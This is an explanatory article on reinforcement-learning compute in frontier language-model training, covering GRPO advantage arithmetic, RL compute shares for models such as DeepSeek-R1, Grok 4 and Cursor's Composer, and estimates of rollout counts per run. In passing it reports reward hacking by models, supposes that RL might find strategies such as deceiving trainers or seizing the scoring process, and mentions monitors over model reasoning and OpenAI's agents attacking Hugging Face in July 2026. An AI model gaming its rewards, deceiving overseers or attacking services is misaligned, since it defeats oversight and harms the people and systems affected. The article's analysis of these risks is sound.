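# Reinforcement-learning compute and rollout counts in frontier AI training

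## What is a rollout, and how does reinforcement learning use it?

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system makes many attempts at a task, a checker grades each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, apply RL after an earlier stage in which the model trains on ordinary text, and since late 2024 they have devoted a growing share of their computing power to it. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the model at one task, from the prompt to the end of its output or actions. A rollout for a maths question consists of written reasoning and an answer, while one for a coding task may be a long series of commands, file edits and test runs. A large training run contains millions of rollouts.

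### Pretraining and the RL stage

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token better. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the Chinese company's account of how it trained its R1 models, reports that the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

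Pretraining produces a base model, which mostly continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Developers usually correct this by fine-tuning the model on example questions and answers before applying RL. For R1-Zero, the first of its R1 models, DeepSeek skipped the fine-tuning and applied RL directly to the base model.

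RL needs a score for every rollout. For earlier chatbots, a second model trained to predict human preferences scored the rollouts. The kind of RL that has grown since late 2024 relies mostly on automatic checks. DeepSeek's maths questions each come with a reference answer, and a rollout scores 1 if its final answer matches and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, software runs the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because a program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct.

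The company also avoided using trained reward models for its reasoning tasks because it considered them prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the designers wanted. It saw this happen with a reward model for helpfulness, when the reward kept rising while the language model's results on competitive programming problems got worse. Automatic checks are harder to exploit, but a test suite with gaps can still pass code that doesn't work.

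*RL compute* covers both generating rollouts and updating the model, and it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip on which developers train most models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or roughly 101,000 GPU-hours, which cost $202,000 at the company's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires knowing how fast the chips ran. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would perform 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, but chips run well below their advertised maximum speed for much of a training job, so conversions nearly always rely on an assumed speed.

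### One training step

The best-documented way to turn scores into updates is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. A *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over possible outputs for a given prompt, and RL shifts those probabilities. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO does not need this second model because it compares each attempt's score with the average for several attempts at the same question.

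GRPO is one example, and other developers may use different methods. Lambert notes that the makers of leading models do not release full details of their training, and he considers DeepSeek's recipe the clearest on record for a reasoning model. Two later algorithms in his survey, GSPO and CISPO, limit the size of updates differently but still compare rollouts within a group.

DeepSeek reports the same batch for R1-Zero and for a smaller model it built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. Each training step uses 32 questions, and the model writes 16 separate outputs for each, which makes 512 rollouts. The rollouts for one question form a *group*, and the number of rollouts in it is the *group size*. Group size varies between runs; Shao and colleagues sampled 64 outputs per question.

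The model first generates the 16 outputs, which differ because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. An output of the 32B model can run to 32,768 tokens, so one step can generate up to about 17 million tokens. (DeepSeek's paper uses "rollout" for a whole generation phase of 8,192 outputs, enough for 16 steps. Here the word always means a single attempt.) Checkers then score the outputs. Scoring needs no GPU memory, but running code against tests is slow, so DeepSeek schedules it to overlap with generation.

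The next operation converts each score into an *advantage*, a number for how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores in the group spread. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 is right and the other 15 are wrong. The average score is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the standard deviation is about 0.242. The right rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about 3.9. Each wrong one gets (0 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or about −0.26. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

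If all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero as well, so the formula taken literally divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to solve maths problems with software tools, includes the usual remedy, a small constant in the denominator, and the result is then plainly zero. (DeepSeek's R1 training also gives a reward for correct formatting, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

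Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the general case for right-or-wrong scores. With k successes in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G. For a group of 16 their formulas give these values:

| Successes out of 16 | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
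| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.24 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

In the last step, the training software updates the model's parameters. For each rollout, it computes the parameter change that would make that output more probable, multiplies the change by the rollout's advantage, and averages the results over the group. The update pushes an output's probability up if its advantage is positive and down if it is negative. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a single update strengthens the detours and oddities in a lucky success along with the reasoning that led to the answer.

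Two safeguards limit how much the model changes. DeepSeek splits its 8,192 outputs into 16 batches and updates the model after each one, so the model has changed fifteen times before it trains on the last batch. GRPO therefore compares each output's probability under the current model with its probability under the model that generated it, and stops pushing that probability further once the ratio has moved too far. A small penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaces with the latest version every 400 steps.

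A lone success has by far the largest advantage in the table, but that does not mean its group produces the largest update. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's update equals the standard deviation multiplied by the difference between the average push from the right answers and the average push from the wrong ones. If that difference stays the same, a group with one success in 16 moves the model about half as far as an evenly split group (0.24 against 0.50). Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the one-success group moves the model less than a quarter as far as the evenly split group (0.06 against 0.25).

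So the choice of normalisation affects how quickly a rare success becomes common. Lambert sees a drawback to each option. Dividing gives too much weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or wrong, while not dividing gives less weight to questions that only one or two attempts solve, which may be the most useful for training. Bay and Yearick's algebra is exact for a single update before the safeguards are applied. Their training experiment is much weaker evidence about large runs, because it simulated 6,000 prompts with one adjustable number each and used no language model.

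Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all incorrect, based on the solve rates that come with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 maths problems. Those rollouts use compute but change the model only through the small penalty term.

### Why the model learns only from what it samples

For rare behaviour, the important case of zero advantage is a group in which every rollout fails. Suppose a question has an excellent solution that the model would write once in a million attempts. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly miss it. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model gets no closer to the solution, because the update is a sum over the rollouts in the group and the solution was not one of them.

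In RL, a model learns from text it generates itself, whereas in pretraining it can learn from text it would never have written. DeepSeek-AI says the web text used in pretraining contained a great deal of maths and code, so R1's base model could produce plausible solutions, and RL then picked out and strengthened the good ones.

An update that makes one output more likely also changes the probability of outputs that nobody sampled, because all of a model's outputs depend on the same parameters. A habit that raises scores on algebra questions, such as checking the answer before finishing, can become more common on physics questions too. When a group contains both successes and failures, the update lowers the probability of the failures, and some of that probability moves to outputs outside the group. Unsampled outputs can therefore become more or less likely during a run, but not because of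 their own scores, since no checker has graded them.

Whether a behaviour gets sampled depends on its *prior probability*, written p, which is the chance that the model shows the behaviour in one rollout before RL begins. For example, a commuter might drive to work by the main road but turn down a back street on a whim about once in 200 trips, so the prior probability of the back street is 1 in 200. The back street may be ten minutes faster, but the commuter can only find that out by taking it, and most months will pass without such a trip. After one quick trip, the commuter takes the back street more often and so has more chances to confirm that it is quick. RL works in the same way, except that it can sample thousands of rollouts at once.

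The probability p depends on both the behaviour and the kind of prompt. A model might check its answer in half of its attempts at hard arithmetic but in almost none of its replies to small talk. The probability also depends on how broadly the behaviour is described. Any exact string of several thousand tokens is so improbable that no run would produce it twice, while "solves the problem by working backwards" covers a huge number of strings and may be quite likely.

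The developer's settings also affect which behaviours appear in rollouts. One is *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A lower value favours tokens that were already likely, so reducing it tends to make rare behaviour rarer. DeepSeek sampled at a temperature of 1 for R1-Zero, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. In the second RL stage of R1, it reduced the temperature to 0.7 because higher values had led to incoherent text.

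Writers on AI risk disagree about whether RL could discover extreme strategies that a pretrained model would almost never attempt, such as deceiving the people who run the training or taking control of the process that assigns the scores. The number of rollouts matters because RL can reward a strategy only if it appears in at least one rollout, and more rollouts make rare strategies more likely to appear.

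## How much of a frontier model's training compute goes to reinforcement learning?

Among the few models with usable figures, the RL share has grown from about 5% or less in early 2025 to more than half in early 2026. The GPU-hours that *DeepSeek-R1* lists work out to an RL share of roughly 5% for a model released in January 2025. In July of that year xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the announcement of a new model from Elon Musk's AI company, described RL "at pretraining scale". Then Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) announced a coding model whose post-training had used more compute than the pretraining of its base model. (*Post-training* is everything a developer does to a model after pretraining, RL included.)

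These models come from different companies and differ enormously in size, so they don't show a trend at any single developer. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated most of the remaining figures from public information. In the table, RL share means RL compute divided by the sum of pretraining and RL compute.

| Model | Released | RL compute | RL share | Disclosed or estimated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
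| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Neither |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Up to 142,000 H800 GPU-hours | About 4.5% | Hours disclosed; share calculated from Epoch AI's figure for pretraining |
| Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | April 2025 | 140,000 H100 GPU-hours, about 10^23 FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed; FLOP and share estimated by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 10 times o1's | Unknown | Epoch AI's reading of an OpenAI chart |
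| Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | Under 10^20 FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | More than 10 times that of earlier runs | Perhaps half, in GPU-hours | Increase disclosed; share inferred from "at pretraining scale" |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | 20 times Composer 1's | Over half, counting all post-training | Disclosed |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | Unknown | At most 85% | Disclosed, but the figure includes some pretraining |

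### DeepSeek's bill for R1

After R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model in several stages, alternating supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) with RL. The company published the GPU-hours for the whole project, again priced at $2 each:

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data for supervised fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
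| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table leaves out the pretraining of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments, which used a smaller model of about 30 billion parameters and Nvidia's older A100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost about $6 million, also at $2 per GPU-hour, which implies about 3 million GPU-hours. The 142,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 are about 4.5% of the total for pretraining and RL. RL's share would be slightly lower if the 41,000 hours for R1 include some fine-tuning.

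It would also be reasonable to leave out R1-Zero, which Nathan Lambert describes in lecture slides as a way to seed reasoning behaviours for the full run. The 41,000 hours for R1 itself are only about 1.3% of the total.

### How far off was the outside estimate?

Before DeepSeek published these costs, Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's RL had taken about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens. By his estimate, RL used about 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining, or 17% of the two combined. DeepSeek's own figure for training R1-Zero and R1 is $284,000, about 28% of Erdil's cost estimate.

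The error in FLOP was probably larger. An H800 performs at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that speed, 142,000 GPU-hours would produce 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP, already below the estimate. The maximum is higher in 8-bit arithmetic, about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second, but no RL run gets near either limit. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that RL runs at 5% to 20% of peak speed. Under that assumption, R1's RL took between 2.5 × 10^22 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so the early estimate was between 4 and 24 times too high.

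The estimate was probably too high because it overstated how much work the chips did. At $2 an hour, $1 million buys 500,000 GPU-hours. To do 6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, each chip would have to run at about a third of its 16-bit peak, which is normal for pretraining and fast for RL. A slower speed would have raised the cost of the same work, yet the actual run was cheaper, so the error most likely came from the figure of 2 trillion tokens.

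Epoch AI based its estimate for Llama-Nemotron Ultra on GPU-hours instead. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100 hours for RL, and Epoch AI assumed the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. That gives 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, against 4 × 10^25 for pretraining Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model from which Nvidia developed Nemotron. R1 used almost the same number of GPU-hours for RL, on H800 chips with the same peak speed as the H100, but the two FLOP estimates differ by a factor of about four. Comparing a token-based estimate with one based on GPU-hours can easily show a difference in compute that doesn't exist.

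For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft disclosed the number of training steps and attempts per step. Epoch AI multiplied these by 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length it read off a graph by eye, and got about 460 million tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the 14-billion-parameter model would need about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Even if the average length were two or three times greater, RL would still be a negligible share of this model's compute.

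DeepSeek publishes its model weights and describes its methods in unusual detail, but outsiders' estimates of its costs were off by a factor of three or more. Estimates for companies that publish less warrant at least as much doubt.

### From o1 to o3

OpenAI's reasoning models set off the rise in RL compute, but the only clear number for them is a ratio between o3 and o1. During the livestream that introduced o3, OpenAI showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. The chart put the final version of o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters did not explain what kind of compute the axis measured.

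Epoch AI argues that the chart almost certainly shows RL compute. Its earliest point, a version of o1 with about 10,000 times less compute than o3, scored around 25%. A model with so little total compute, including pretraining, could hardly attempt such problems. If the chart showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 with barely any pretraining, which makes little sense.

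The effect of a tenfold increase in RL compute on RL's share of training compute depends on the starting share. If o1 and o3 had the same pretraining, o3 used ten times as much RL compute, and RL made up a fraction s of o1's training compute, then RL made up 10s ÷ (1 + 9s) of o3's. A starting share of 1% rises to 9%, 5% rises to 34%, and 10% rises to 53%.

The assumption of equal pretraining may be roughly correct. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the chip and AI industry research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of OpenAI's progress came only from post-training and more RL. If that is right, every increase in RL compute over this period also raised RL's share of training compute.

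Epoch AI reached a compatible conclusion about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop in total compute to OpenAI's decision to focus on post-training, where extra compute brought better returns. It adds that OpenAI could not readily have scaled post-training to GPT-4.5's total compute at the time. So RL could have been a large part of GPT-5's training compute and still have used less compute than OpenAI's largest pretraining run up to then. Neither Epoch AI's argument nor SemiAnalysis's claim establishes a percentage for GPT-5.

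### Grok 4 and the several meanings of "ten times"

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by Epoch AI that "the amount being spent on the second, RL stage is small for all players". According to Amodei, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough to get huge gains, and companies were working quickly to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. DeepSeek's bill of $294,000 falls between the $100,000 and $1 million he mentioned. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described the laboratories' RL spending as generally small compared with their pretraining spending.

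xAI announced Grok 4 the following month. The company said it had used Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL at pretraining scale, on "over an order of magnitude more compute" than earlier runs had used. It also claimed a sixfold gain in the compute efficiency of its training. If that gain came on top of the extra compute, the amount of RL that xAI did grew faster than its GPU-hours.

Accounts of the Grok 4 launch differ on what the factor of ten refers to. The Information reported that xAI spent ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed Grok 4 used ten times more RL compute than any rival model. Musk said at the same event that xAI had increased its training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, for "100 times more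 training than Grok 2".

xAI could not verify Ba's claim, because its rivals don't publish their RL compute. Musk's claim fits poorly with the comparison that The Information reported. If both models had the same amount of pretraining, Grok 4's RL equalled its pretraining, and Grok 3's RL was a tenth of that, total compute would have gone from 1.1 units to 2 units, less than a doubling. A tenfold rise in total compute would need either much more pretraining or an RL stage several times larger than pretraining, and xAI's announcement describes neither.

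"At pretraining scale" could also mean either that RL took as many GPU-hours as pretraining or only that it ran on as many GPUs at once. Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but cautions that the xAI statements behind these numbers are often vague. If half of that went to RL, the RL stage used about 123 million GPU-hours, more than 800 times as many as R1's, and cost around $245 million. Colossus could have supplied those hours in about 26 days of running continuously, so the first reading is at least physically plausible. On these assumptions, RL spending reached the "hundreds of millions" mentioned in Amodei's essay within about six months.

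### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, said that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. For Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, the company scaled RL "20x further" than for Composer 1 while keeping the same pretrained model. Cursor published no GPU-hours, so the size of the run is unknown.

These two statements allow a rough guess about Composer 1. If nearly all of Composer 1.5's post-training compute was RL, and that compute only just exceeded pretraining, then Composer 1's RL used about 5% as much compute as pretraining, which is close to R1's proportion. Cursor would then have gone from an R1-like recipe to one that used more compute for RL than for pretraining in a single update, a few months after Composer 1 came out.

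Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL". The model starts from a checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the remaining 15% is presumably the compute Moonshot spent on it. As Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor trained the previous version from the same checkpoint in two phases, first continued pretraining on a data mix that emphasised code, then large-scale RL. If Composer 2.5 followed the same plan, its RL share is below 85% by whatever amount the continued pretraining used.

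A company in Cursor's position would likely have a high RL share because it started with a base model that another company had already pretrained and spent its own compute on later training. A developer that pretrains a much larger model needs more RL compute to reach half of the total. Cursor is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times more total compute. That model's RL share could be lower than Composer 2.5's even if its RL compute is several times higher.

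### What counts in the denominator

Even exact numbers for a model would leave several possible shares, because developers and analysts do not all divide by the same thing.

A final training run is only part of what a company spends on developing a model. It also pays for small-scale experiments, synthetic data, failed ideas and models it never releases. Denain and Wu, who also work with Epoch AI's data, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on compute for research and development. For OpenAI in 2024 they used an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from the documents the companies filed when they went public in January 2026. They estimated the cost of the final runs from the FLOP of each released model, an assumed chip efficiency and an assumed rental price:

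| Company | Period of spending | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

In all three cases, the final runs, including both pretraining and post-training, account for less than a quarter of the spending. These estimates have wide error bars. Hailuo 02, a video model that Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12%.

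If a company uses 10% of its research compute on final training runs, and RL takes 5% of a final run, that RL stage uses 0.5% of the company's research compute. RL's total share is larger by an unknown amount, because trying out new tasks, graders and algorithms takes many training runs that never contribute to a released model.

Lambert's (2026) slides, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduce a SemiAnalysis chart that estimates the combined company-wide compute of Anthropic and OpenAI by type of work. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share of pretraining falls from 67% to 7%, while the combined share of post-training and RL rises from 5% to 55%. The remainder includes the compute that runs models for customers. Excluding the remainder, the combined share of post-training and RL rises from 7% to 89%.

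The later quarters on that chart are estimates, and outsiders cannot check the earlier ones against company records. The chart also probably counts experiments under the type of training they belong to. Otherwise, its figure of 67% of all compute for pretraining in early 2024 would be hard to reconcile with the finding that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of its research spending that year. The share in any particular model's final run could therefore be much lower than 89%.

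Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, provides weaker evidence of the same shift. Its head of product for RL environments said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months before (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). That figure measures one supplier's business and gives little indication of how many GPU-hours its customers devote to RL.

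### GPU-hours or FLOP?

The unit of measurement can change the answer as much as the denominator. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, because a model writes its rollouts one token at a time, while in pretraining the chips process long stretches of existing text in parallel. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% of peak speed for pretraining and 5% to 20% for RL. (Their appendix gives a still lower range for RL, 1% to 10%.)

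Grok 4 may have received equal GPU-hours of pretraining and RL, which would make its RL share 50% by time. At the geometric midpoints of the ranges above, pretraining performs about 2.3 times as many operations per GPU-hour as RL, so the RL share of FLOP would be about 30%. With the appendix's lower range, it would be about 12%. Denain and Wu chose these values for H800 chips, so they are only a rough guide to xAI's cluster.

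The same issue arises within the RL stage, between generating rollouts and updating the model. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. The update takes another forward pass and a backward pass, or about 6 FLOP per parameter in total. By this count, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP. But if generation runs at 5% of peak speed and the update at 30%, generation takes two-thirds of the time. This is why SemiAnalysis can describe RL as heavy on inference (running a model to produce output) even though most of the arithmetic happens in the updates. Epoch AI's rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for Phi-4-reasoning matches the update alone, and adding generation would raise that estimate by a third.

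RL also needs compute that belongs to neither activity. Lambert points out that for tasks without a simple right answer, developers rely heavily on other language models to grade the rollouts. Long tasks add to the compute because the model must keep a growing record of its earlier steps in the chips' memory. In a production run at Microsoft AI, the median rollout lasted 7 minutes for maths and science and 93 minutes for software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. Some companies also run a monitor over the model's reasoning. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Developers have no common rule for which of these uses to count as RL compute.

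### RL compute inherited from other models

A model can also benefit from RL done on other models, which isn't counted in its own RL compute. Before their RL stages, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning went through supervised fine-tuning, and much of the data was reasoning text from models already trained with RL. Nvidia used text from DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used text from OpenAI's o3-mini. Both models matched strong reasoning models on some tests, though RL made up less than 1% of training compute for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01% for Phi-4-reasoning. Epoch AI concluded that a good test score is weak evidence of how much RL compute a developer used.

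DeepSeek's smaller R1 models are an extreme case. The company made them by distillation, fine-tuning existing open models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, on 800,000 examples. This step used no RL compute, but the reasoning habits in the examples came from R1. Companies can also distill another company's models without permission. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models in a distillation campaign.

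Recent training methods make this transfer part of a single project. Lambert describes a recipe that Xiaomi introduced with its MiMo-V2-Flash model and that DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and others have since adopted. The developer trains several specialist models, each with RL in its own field, and then trains one final model to imitate them all. An RL share that covers only the last step would leave out the specialists, where most of the RL takes place. If the share includes them, the total should also include their supervised training, and the "final run" then consists of several training runs.

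## How many rollouts does one training run contain?

Published recipes use from about 13,000 rollouts for a small search agent to 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers of leading models rarely publish the settings of their largest runs. A rough estimate for a frontier run is 30 million to 1.3 billion rollouts, with a middle guess of about 200 million.

There are two ways to find the rollout count, N. One uses the training settings:

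N = prompts per step × group size × steps

The other uses the compute:

N = RL compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per rollout)

The training settings give an exact rollout count. The compute formula also works for runs with unpublished settings, but it requires an average rollout length and, for developers who disclose only GPU-hours, a guess at how fast the chips ran.

### Counting from the training settings

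The table lists five runs with published values for all three settings. Epoch AI took the Phi-4-reasoning values from Microsoft's technical report. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two open models on maths problems to study how RL changes the way a model solves them. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the configuration of SimpleRL-Zoo, a 2025 project that applied RL to open models of several sizes. *Glasseek* (2026) describes the training of an agent that researches questions by searching.

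| Run | Parameters | Steps | Prompts per step | Group size | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Glasseek* | 9 billion | 100 | 16 | 8 | 12,800 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 90 | 64 | 8 | 46,080 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 1.5 billion and up | About 100 | 1,024 | 8 | About 819,000 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 and 14 billion | 200 | 512 | 16 | 1,638,400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 10,400 | 32 | 16 | 5,324,800 |

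R1-Zero is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek calls the ones in use active.

Larger developers don't always generate more rollouts per run. Each academic run by Cheng and colleagues generated 36 times as many rollouts as the RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Microsoft had already fine-tuned its model on reasoning text from o3-mini, which may be why it needed so little RL. By contrast, R1-Zero started as a base model with no fine-tuning.

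Step counts are a poor guide to N because developers define a step differently. R1-Zero took 52 times as many steps as the runs of Cheng and colleagues but generated only about three times as many rollouts. Both projects generated 8,192 outputs per round, as did SimpleRL-Zoo, but DeepSeek counted each of a round's 16 batches as a step, while Cheng and colleagues counted the whole round as one. Multiplying R1-Zero's 10,400 steps by 8,192 would therefore give 85 million rollouts, 16 times too many.

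The rollouts in *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which describes a model trained for machine-learning engineering, are easy to miscount in a similar way. Each round of generation produces 256 attempts, 16 for each of 16 prompts, and the training software makes two updates from them, so multiplying 256 by the number of updates would give twice the true count.

The word "rollout" is also ambiguous. The Frontis-MA1 paper, like DeepSeek's, uses it to mean a whole round of generation, while *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on software for large-scale post-training, calls a single attempt a trajectory. An agent that takes 200 turns to fix a bug in one attempt has produced one rollout.

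R1's rollouts are harder to count than R1-Zero's because *DeepSeek-R1* gives no step count for the first RL stage. It reports that the second stage lasted 1,700 steps and kept most of the first stage's settings, which implies about 870,000 rollouts. If R1's 41,000 GPU-hours produced rollouts at the same rate as R1-Zero's 101,000, R1 added about 2.2 million rollouts, for a total of roughly 7.5 million across the project.

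### Checking R1-Zero's count against its compute

Because DeepSeek published both the settings and the GPU-hours for R1-Zero, the run can test how well the compute formula works.

If generating a token and training on it takes 8 FLOP per active parameter, R1-Zero, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. DeepSeek also runs each output through the reference copy of the model, which would add about 2 FLOP per parameter. An H800 running at its 16-bit peak for 101,000 hours would perform 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

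The formula also needs a rollout length. DeepSeek says only that R1-Zero's reasoning ran to "hundreds to thousands of tokens", but it gives average lengths for the answers it later collected from a partly trained R1 for supervised fine-tuning. These were 6,094 tokens for maths, 7,436 for code, 4,929 for science and 2,739 for logic puzzles, or about 6,500 across all the answers.

With 6,500 tokens per rollout, the answer depends on the assumed chip speed:

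| Speed, as a share of 16-bit peak | Tokens | Implied rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 billion | 1.9 million |
| 5% | 61 billion | 9.4 million |
| 10% | 122 billion | 19 million |
| 20% | 243 billion | 37 million |

The true count is 5.3 million rollouts, which implies that the chips ran at about 3% of peak. That is below the 5% to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for RL in their main analysis, but within the 1% to 10% in their appendix. The 3% estimate may be too low, because the example answers may be shorter than typical R1-Zero rollouts. DeepSeek kept only correct, readable answers, and failed attempts often continue until they reach the length limit. If rollouts averaged 15,000 tokens, the chips ran at about 7% of peak.

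DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's outputs at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that, so the whole run could have produced at most about 211 billion tokens.

That ceiling rules out the early estimate published by Epoch AI that R1's RL generated about 2 trillion tokens. Adding R1's estimated 2.2 million rollouts at 32,768 tokens each raises the ceiling to only about 282 billion tokens, a seventh of the published figure. For 7.5 million rollouts to total 2 trillion tokens, they would have to average about 267,000 tokens each, four times the highest limit DeepSeek set.

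The estimate's compute per token was sound, since 6 × 10^23 FLOP divided by 2 trillion tokens is also 3 × 10^11 FLOP per token. But at 6,500 tokens per rollout, the project generated about 49 billion tokens, so the estimate's token count was roughly 40 times too high. Most of that error cancelled out in the cost, because the estimate also assumed chips running about 12 times faster than 3% of peak.

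The formula is more useful for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, for which Nvidia disclosed 140,000 H100-hours of RL. The model has 253 billion parameters, so each token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP if all the parameters are active. With 6,500 tokens per rollout and the 30% of peak that Epoch AI assumed, the formula gives about 11.5 million rollouts. At the 3% implied by R1-Zero, it gives about 1.2 million. The estimate can therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten when only GPU-hours are disclosed.

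For Phi-4-reasoning, the formula provides no check at all, because Epoch AI's FLOP figure was itself calculated from the 46,080 rollouts.

### How long is a rollout?

Maths and science answers typically run to thousands of tokens, while agent tasks can run to hundreds of thousands. The most detailed data on agent tasks gives time instead of tokens. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of 1 million rollouts from one day of a production run:

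| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Questions about images | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Duration is an imperfect measure of a rollout's length in tokens because an agent spends part of its time waiting for tools. The maths and competitive programming tasks both take a single turn, so the difference between 7 and 34 minutes probably reflects about a fivefold difference in tokens. Software engineering tasks can't be compared this way because tests and file operations add to the time.

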